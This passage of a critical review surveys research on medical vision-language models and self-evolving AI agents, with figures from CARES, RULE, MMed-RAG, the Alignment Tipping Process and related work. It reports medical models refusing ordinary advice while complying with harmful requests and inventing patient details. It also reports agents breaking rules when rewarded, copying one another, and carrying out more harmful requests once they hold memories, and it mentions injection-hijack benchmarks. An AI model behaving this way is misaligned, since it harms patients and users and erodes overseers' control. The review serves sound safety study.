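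*CARES* (Xia, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested four medical vision-language models and two general ones on factual accuracy (including awareness of uncertainty), fairness, safety, privacy and robustness. It used about 18,000 medical images and 41,000 questions, covering 16 types of imaging and 27 parts of the body. Accuracy was below 50% on most of the datasets.

The models were also overconfident. When the team asked whether they were sure of their answers, confident errors made up 38% of LLaVA-Med's responses and between 53% and 59% of those from the other three medical models. Qwen-VL-Chat, a general model, had the lowest share, at 17%.

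The medical models' caution was badly targeted. LLaVA-Med refused 30% of requests to hide a condition, exaggerate it or recommend the wrong treatment, but up to 90% of ordinary requests for medical advice. The other medical models refused almost none of the harmful requests. When asked for a patient's marital status or social security number, all four medical models refused less than 3% of the time, although the details they gave were usually invented. Most models were more accurate for patients aged 40 to 60 than for elderly patients.

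The robustness tests examine distribution shift, an older concern of Yao's. Xia and colleagues added heavy noise to chest X-rays and told the models that they could decline to answer. MedVInT never declined, and its accuracy fell by 19 points, to 64.4%. Two models trained on radiology images answered almost every question about pictures of the eye. These results fit the first step of the survey's chain from unfamiliar data to hallucination.

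CARES used GPT-4 both to turn medical reports into open-ended questions and to grade the answers, so GPT-4's errors could affect the questions and the grades. The team detected refusals by looking for words such as "sorry", which can miss refusals that are worded differently.

### When a reference report misleads

One remedy for factual errors is retrieval-augmented generation, which gives a model relevant documents along with the question. For a chest X-ray, the system retrieves reports on similar X-rays and adds them to the prompt. But those reports describe other patients, so a model that correctly detects no nodule in a scan may change its answer when a retrieved report mentions one.

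*RULE* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) found that between 47% and 59% of the errors LLaVA-Med-1.5 made when given retrieved reports were on questions it had answered correctly without them.

The first chooses how many reports to retrieve. For each candidate number k, the team measures the error rate on a set of test questions and calculates a p-value, which is small when that result would be unlikely if the true error rate were above a chosen limit α. They keep k only if

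p(k) ≤ δ / m,

where m is the number of candidates and δ is the acceptable chance of a mistake. With five candidates and δ at 10%, each must pass at 2%. The true error rate for every k that passes is then below α with probability at least 1 − δ. The guarantee assumes that new cases come from the same population as the test questions, so it would not necessarily hold at another hospital.

The second part is preference training. The team collects questions that the model answers correctly on its own but incorrectly when given the reports. For each question, the correct answer becomes the preferred response and the incorrect answer the dispreferred one. The team then trains the model on these pairs with DPO.

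| LLaVA-Med-1.5, accuracy on yes-or-no questions (%) | IU-Xray (chest) | Harvard-FairVLMed (eye) | MIMIC-CXR (chest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reports | 75.47 | 63.03 | 75.79 |
| Retrieved reports | 77.15 | 66.21 | 67.35 |
| Reports, number chosen by the test | 78.62 | 80.61 | 76.54 |
| Reports and preference training | 84.07 | 84.81 | 80.14 |
| Both parts of RULE | 87.84 | 87.12 | 83.92 |

Plain retrieval made the model worse on MIMIC-CXR, and preference training accounts for much of the recovery. But RULE's advantage there is smaller than it appears in the table, because beam search, a standard way of choosing a model's output words, scored 81.56% on the same questions without retrieved reports or extra training.

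In *MMed-RAG*, Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2024) looked for a second failure, in which the model copies the report and ignores the scan. They replaced each image with a noisy, unrelated one but kept the reports retrieved for the original. In 55.08% of the cases the model had got wrong with the replacement image alone, adding the reports led it to the answer that was correct for the original image, though nothing in the replacement supported it.

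MMed-RAG first identifies the type of image and uses a search model built for it. It then ranks the reports by similarity and cuts the list where similarity drops sharply. Its preference training uses three kinds of pairs. The first repeats RULE's correction for misleading reports, and the second rewards the model for using a report that helps. The third ranks a correct answer given with the real image above the same answer given with an unrelated image, which trains the model to rely on the image.

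With MMed-RAG, copying fell to 28.19% and over-reliance on reports fell from 43.31% to 8.38%. However, the paper defines over-reliance in two ways, once as a share of previously correct answers and once as a share of errors. Accuracy was slightly higher than RULE's on IU-Xray (89.54%) and slightly lower on MIMIC-CXR (83.57%). The main gain over RULE was on pathology images, where MMed-RAG raised accuracy on one dataset from 68.97% to 72.95%.

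The third method, by Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2024), in *MMedPO*, gives more weight to mistakes that matter clinically. A wrong answer about "a gallstone in the right lobe of the lung" is too easy to reject to be of much use. GPT-4o therefore picks the worst of the model's own wrong answers, or writes a plausible one if none is bad enough. Several medical language models then score its clinical relevance in turn, each accepting or revising the previous score. For a second set of pairs, the team adds noise to the part of the scan where a visual tool has located disease, and the tool's confidence supplies the score. After rescaling, the score s multiplies the usual DPO loss:

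L = s × L(DPO).

A pair with s = 2 therefore counts twice as much in training as one with s = 1. Zhu and colleagues report average gains of 14.2% on medical questions and 51.7% on written reports over earlier preference methods. But the weights depend on AI judges, which, by MJ-Bench's argument, also need to be tested in that role.

### What the medical scores leave out

The percentage gains in these papers are relative, and some combine different measures. MMed-RAG's abstract gives an average improvement of 43.8% in "factual accuracy", which is the average of an 18.5% gain on questions and a 69.1% gain on reports. The report score measures how closely the wording matches a doctor's report, so a report that says "evidence of pneumonia" can score well against one that says "no evidence of pneumonia" because they share most of their words.

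Accuracy on yes-or-no questions is easier to interpret, but it counts missed findings and false findings equally. On IU-Xray, RULE had an accuracy of 87.84%, a recall of 80.79% and a precision of 75.41%. The model missed about one in five of the findings that were present, and about a quarter of the findings it reported were absent. Whether that is acceptable depends on the disease and on how a doctor uses the answer.

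GPT-4 also wrote RULE's questions from existing reports, so the test covers only what a report mentioned and GPT-4 extracted correctly. Xia and colleagues leave safety, fairness, robustness and privacy in clinical settings to later research. A test of these models in their intended role would have to compare doctors' decisions and their patients' outcomes with and without a model's help.

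## Whether alignment lasts in agents that keep learning

A developer can test a judge or a medical model before release and expect the same behaviour afterwards, as long as nobody retrains it. That is harder with a self-evolving agent, a model that acts on a user's behalf (for example, by running code or ordering supplies) and changes its behaviour after release by learning from experience. Han, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Alignment Tipping Process* that this learning can weaken the alignment a developer trained into the agent. "Alignment" here has the broader sense of behaviour that matches what people want. Yao is the paper's last author, and the team revised it in February 2026.

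The paper describes two ways agents come to break rules. In "self-interested exploration", a single agent gets a higher reward when it breaks a rule, and its record of past rewards makes it more likely to break the rule again. In "imitative strategy diffusion", agents see others succeed by breaking rules and copy them.

Neither route changes the model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training. After round r, the test program adds the agent's decision d and its reward R to a history,

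Hᵣ = Hᵣ₋₁ ∪ {(dᵣ, Rᵣ)},

and puts that history in the next prompt. The underlying model is the same in the last round as in the first, so deleting the history should bring back the original behaviour.

### One agent and its own record

The October version tested the first route with 16 role-play settings. In one, the agent is a baker who may buy flour only from Store A, although Store B is cheaper. The team used either DPO or GRPO to train some copies of each model to follow such rules. In GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to the same question, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. The test then rewarded breaking the rule more than following it, to imitate a lapse in supervision.

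| Share of 64 test prompts on which the agent broke the rule (%) | Round 1 | Round 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no extra training | 42.2 | 57.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, DPO | 29.7 | 43.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, GRPO | 23.4 | 46.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no extra training | 50.0 | 73.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, DPO | 18.8 | 45.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GRPO | 7.8 | 20.3 |

Every version broke the rule more often by the end. The abstract describes the aligned models as "converging toward unaligned states", but the table only partly supports this, because rule-breaking rose by similar amounts in the untrained models. The trained models' advantage over their untrained counterparts shrank in two of the four cases and grew in the other two. For Llama with GRPO, it grew from 42 points to 53. It seems that a visible reward leads every version to break the rule more often, but that the training keeps much of its effect. The team also chose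 settings with no moral weight, so the results are weak evidence about harmful behaviour.

A second test used agents trained to write code to solve hard mathematics problems. The worry was that success on easy problems would teach them to stop writing code. The October results were unconvincing, because Qwen3-8B used the code tool only 8% of the time at the start, and losing those uses can hardly explain why the GRPO version's accuracy fell by 29 points. The accuracy figures are also consistent with a test of just 24 problems.

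The February revision has a better version of the test, with a smaller model (Qwen3-4B-Thinking) and 157 hard problems. The agent solves easy arithmetic problems, summarizes its results as it goes, and receives a hard problem in the final round. For each problem, it chooses between writing Python code, which carries a penalty of 0.7, and reasoning unaided, which carries a penalty of 0.2. Over five rounds, the GRPO version's tool use on hard problems fell from 57.3% to 17.2% (63 fewer problems), and its accuracy on them fell from 59.2% to 45.2% (22 fewer correct). Smaller differences, such as the final gap of about two problems between the DPO version and the untrained model, mean little in a test of this size.

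Whether this drift is self-interested depends on the payoffs. If a correct answer earns R and the tool raises the chance of a correct answer by Δp, the tool is worth its extra cost when

R × Δp > 0.5.

The reward for solving an easy problem was 1.2, so the tool was worth using only if it raised accuracy by about 42 percentage points. An agent that already solves nearly all easy problems should skip it. The reward for a hard problem was 5.0, so the tool needed to add only 10 percentage points. At that level, the GRPO version's average net reward on hard problems fell from about 2.5 to about 2.0. An agent pursuing its own interest would not have made this change. It looks more like overgeneralization, with a habit that works on easy problems carrying over to hard ones. The models in Yao's early work similarly relied on cues that failed outside their training data.

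However, a sample prompt in the revised paper offers a reward of 1.2 and contains an olympiad geometry problem. If the agents saw that figure with the hard problems, abandoning the tool would have raised their average payoff slightly, from 0.22 to 0.26, and self-interest would again be a possible explanation. The prompt also requires the agent to draw at least one "actionable insight" from its record, which encourages it to generalize from very few cases.

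### Deviation that spreads by imitation

For the second route, Han and colleagues had eight copies of Qwen3-8B play a game for three rounds. Each agent chose whether to "collude". If the number of colluders reached a threshold, every agent's capital grew by 20%. If it fell short, the colluders lost 20% and the others kept what they had. After each round, each agent saw what the others had done.

At a threshold of four, 76.8% of the untrained agents colluded in the first round, compared with 57.1% after DPO and 35.7% after GRPO. Collusion in later rounds depended mainly on the threshold. It usually succeeded early and then spread at thresholds of two or four, but at six or eight it usually failed and often fell almost to zero by the third round. After one success at a threshold of four, all the GRPO agents colluded in the next round. The size of the reward mattered less, except in borderline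 cases.

This is good evidence that agents respond to one another's results, but "collusion" is a misleading name for what they did. In the sample prompt, each agent decides whether to invest $1 million in a shared pool, and success enriches everyone. Nobody loses when the agents cooperate, and the prompt contains no rule against it. The agents had learned in training to prefer keeping their money, but dropped that preference when they saw that investing worked.

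Self-interest does not fully explain the spread either. With a threshold of four, investing helps an agent only if exactly three others invest, because everyone gains once the threshold is met. In one game that the paper describes in detail, five agents invested in the first round, seven in the second and all eight in the third. The late joiners would have earned the same by keeping their money, as long as the others kept investing. They seem to have copied the majority or misunderstood the payoffs.

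The revision adds a bargaining test with the opposite result. Two groups negotiate over a number, such as a city's night-time noise limit, which bar owners want raised and residents want lowered. An agent breaks its role if it proposes a change in the wrong direction or no change. The team trained the model with DPO on examples from 24 negotiations and tested it on 87 others. The trained model kept violations low, which counts against a general tendency for alignment to decay. Whether it decays seems to depend on which behavior the agent's experience rewards.

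### Evidence from other groups

The strongest independent support comes from an experiment in which misbehaviour brought no reward. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let seven models build up memories of harmless tasks, such as navigating websites. They then gave the agents harmful requests, adding the three most relevant memories to the prompt at each step. As in Han and colleagues' work, the weights never changed.

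To rule out prompt length as the cause, the team replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length. The table gives the share of harmful web requests that each agent carried out.

| Model | No memories (%) | Harmless memories (%) | Extra instructions instead (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
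| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

The memories therefore caused most of the increase. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the memories being records of completed tasks, which show an agent how to proceed but give it no examples of when to stop. Retrieving more memories made the agents less safe, and none of the models recovered as they gained experience.

Some of the increase reflects greater competence. In the household tests, 18% to 39% of the switches from safe to unsafe behaviour happened mainly because the memories helped the model produce output in the right format. Those models had been safe partly because they could not complete the task.

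When the agents also remembered refusing harmful requests, they became safer but started to refuse harmless ones. This is a more worrying form of decay than the one Han and colleagues describe, because it can happen without rewards for breaking rules or a failure of supervision. It also supports overgeneralization as the explanation for the tool test.

Surveys published in 2026 take the problem seriously, but one overstates the evidence. In *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) cite the Alignment Tipping Process as empirical confirmation that "small perturbations compound into catastrophic misalignment", although nothing in that work's flour-buying or investment tests was close to catastrophic. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), who reviewed 683 papers for *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, are more measured. They argue that harmless information can become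 unsafe when an agent reuses it outside the conditions in which it was valid. They also consider repeatedly keeping whatever works locally a possible cause of drift, but think usefulness and safety need not conflict.

### The agents that Yao's group builds

While studying this risk, Yao and his collaborators were also building agents that improve themselves. Unlike the systems in the tipping experiments, these agents change the model's weights, so deleting a history would not undo the change. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) lists this as a separate danger, noting that self-training can make a model less likely to refuse unsafe requests.

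Xia, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Agent0*, start with two copies of one model and no human-written training data. A "curriculum agent" invents problems and an "executor" tries to solve them, with the help of a code interpreter. The executor answers each problem ten times. If p is the share of answers that agree with the most common one, the curriculum agent earns

1 − 2|p − 0.5|,

plus a bonus when the executor uses its tool and a penalty for repetitive problems. A problem on which five of the ten answers agree earns the full 1, while one on which nine agree earns only 0.2. The executor then trains on problems of middling difficulty, treating its most common answer as correct, and the cycle repeats.

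After three cycles, the average mathematics score of Qwen3-8B-Base had risen from 49.2% to 58.2%, though access to the code interpreter without any training had raised it to 53.2%. The most common answer can be wrong, so the method gives less weight to problems on which the answers disagree. The curriculum agent's problems also came to require 2.60 tool calls each, up from 1.65. In the tipping experiment, by contrast, easy problems and a penalty for using tools reduced their use. Experience can evidently strengthen or weaken a habit, depending on the tasks and rewards.

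Agent0 runs all its code in a sandbox, an environment with no access to outside systems. In their ethics statement, Xia and colleagues advise anyone deploying such a system to monitor it continuously so that the problems it invents do not lead it toward unsafe behaviour. They cite the tipping paper in the main text, but only for the point that self-training is limited by what a model already knows.

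In *SkillRL*, Xia, Chen and colleagues (2026) use a stronger model, OpenAI's o3, to turn an agent's successes and failures into short written "skills". The agent consults these skills during reinforcement learning, and o3 adds new ones where the agent keeps failing. On ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, the agent completed 89.9% of tasks, compared with 77.6% for GRPO without skills. *Agent Skill Evaluation and Evolution* (2026), a survey, points out that results of this kind do not show whether the gain comes from the skills or the improved model. The SkillRL agent also trained on demonstrations by o3 before reinforcement learning began, which makes the comparison harder to interpret.

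MetaClaw is the closest of the three to the agents that the tipping paper warns about, because it learns while serving a user. Xia, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MetaClaw*, combine two processes:

- When the agent fails, another model studies the failure and writes a new skill, such as "always make a backup before changing a file". The system adds relevant skills to later prompts straight away.
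- The system saves records of later work and uses reinforcement learning to update the weights while the user is away. It detects absence from the user's sleep schedule, keyboard activity and calendar.

Each record includes the version number of the skill library in use at the time. When the library changes, the system discards the older records, so it does not penalize the model for a mistake that a new skill has already corrected.

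The team tested MetaClaw on 346 questions spread over 30 simulated working days. Skills alone raised the accuracy of Kimi-K2.5, an open model, from 21.4% to 28.3%, and adding weight updates raised it to 40.6%, close to the 41.1% that GPT-5.2 scored without MetaClaw. The share of file tasks completed without error rose from 2.0% to 16.5%, but only after the weight updates. Performance on multiple-choice questions fell slightly as the model shifted toward working with files, a mild example of training on one task weakening another.

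The backup rule shows that experience can also make an agent more careful. But MetaClaw learns skills from failed tasks, and completing a task the agent should have refused may not count as a failure. Its weight updates also depend on scores from an AI judge, so they are subject to the problems that Yao's group found with such judges. Xia and colleagues measured accuracy and task completion but did not test whether the agent's alignment changed as it learned. The only limitation they name in their conclusion is that MetaClaw relies on the user's settings to detect when the user is away.

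### Proposed safeguards

Han and colleagues recommend monitoring groups of agents, intervening before deviations spread, and developing alignment methods that continue to work during deployment. *SEA-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for self-evolving agents by other researchers, recommends enforcing limits through permissions and sandboxes, because an agent's own safeguards can fail when it draws the wrong lessons from experience. These limits would stop a drifting agent from reaching files or accounts it has no permission to use, but not from misusing the access it has.

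*SafeEvolve* (Mao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) uses learning from experience to make agents safer. The system uses an agent's failures to propose one change at a time to its safety instructions or skills. It runs the old and new versions on the same tasks and accepts the change only if the average score improves by a set margin and safety, ordinary performance and execution quality don't get worse. It records each change so that developers can reverse it. The team then trains the model to use the accepted instructions and skills, in a sequence much like SkillRL's.

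With Qwen3.5-4B, SafeEvolve raised the refusal rate on AgentHarm, a test of harmful requests, from 29.0% to 83.8%. On AgentDojo, which tests whether instructions hidden in web pages or files can hijack the agent, successful attacks fell from 2.4% to 0.8%, and performance on ordinary tasks rose slightly. These results suggest that learning can improve safety when developers reward safety directly and check each change, neither of which happened in the tipping experiments. Keeping the improvement once the agent goes back to learning from ordinary work is a harder test, and Chen and colleagues found little research that evaluates repaired agents at that stage.
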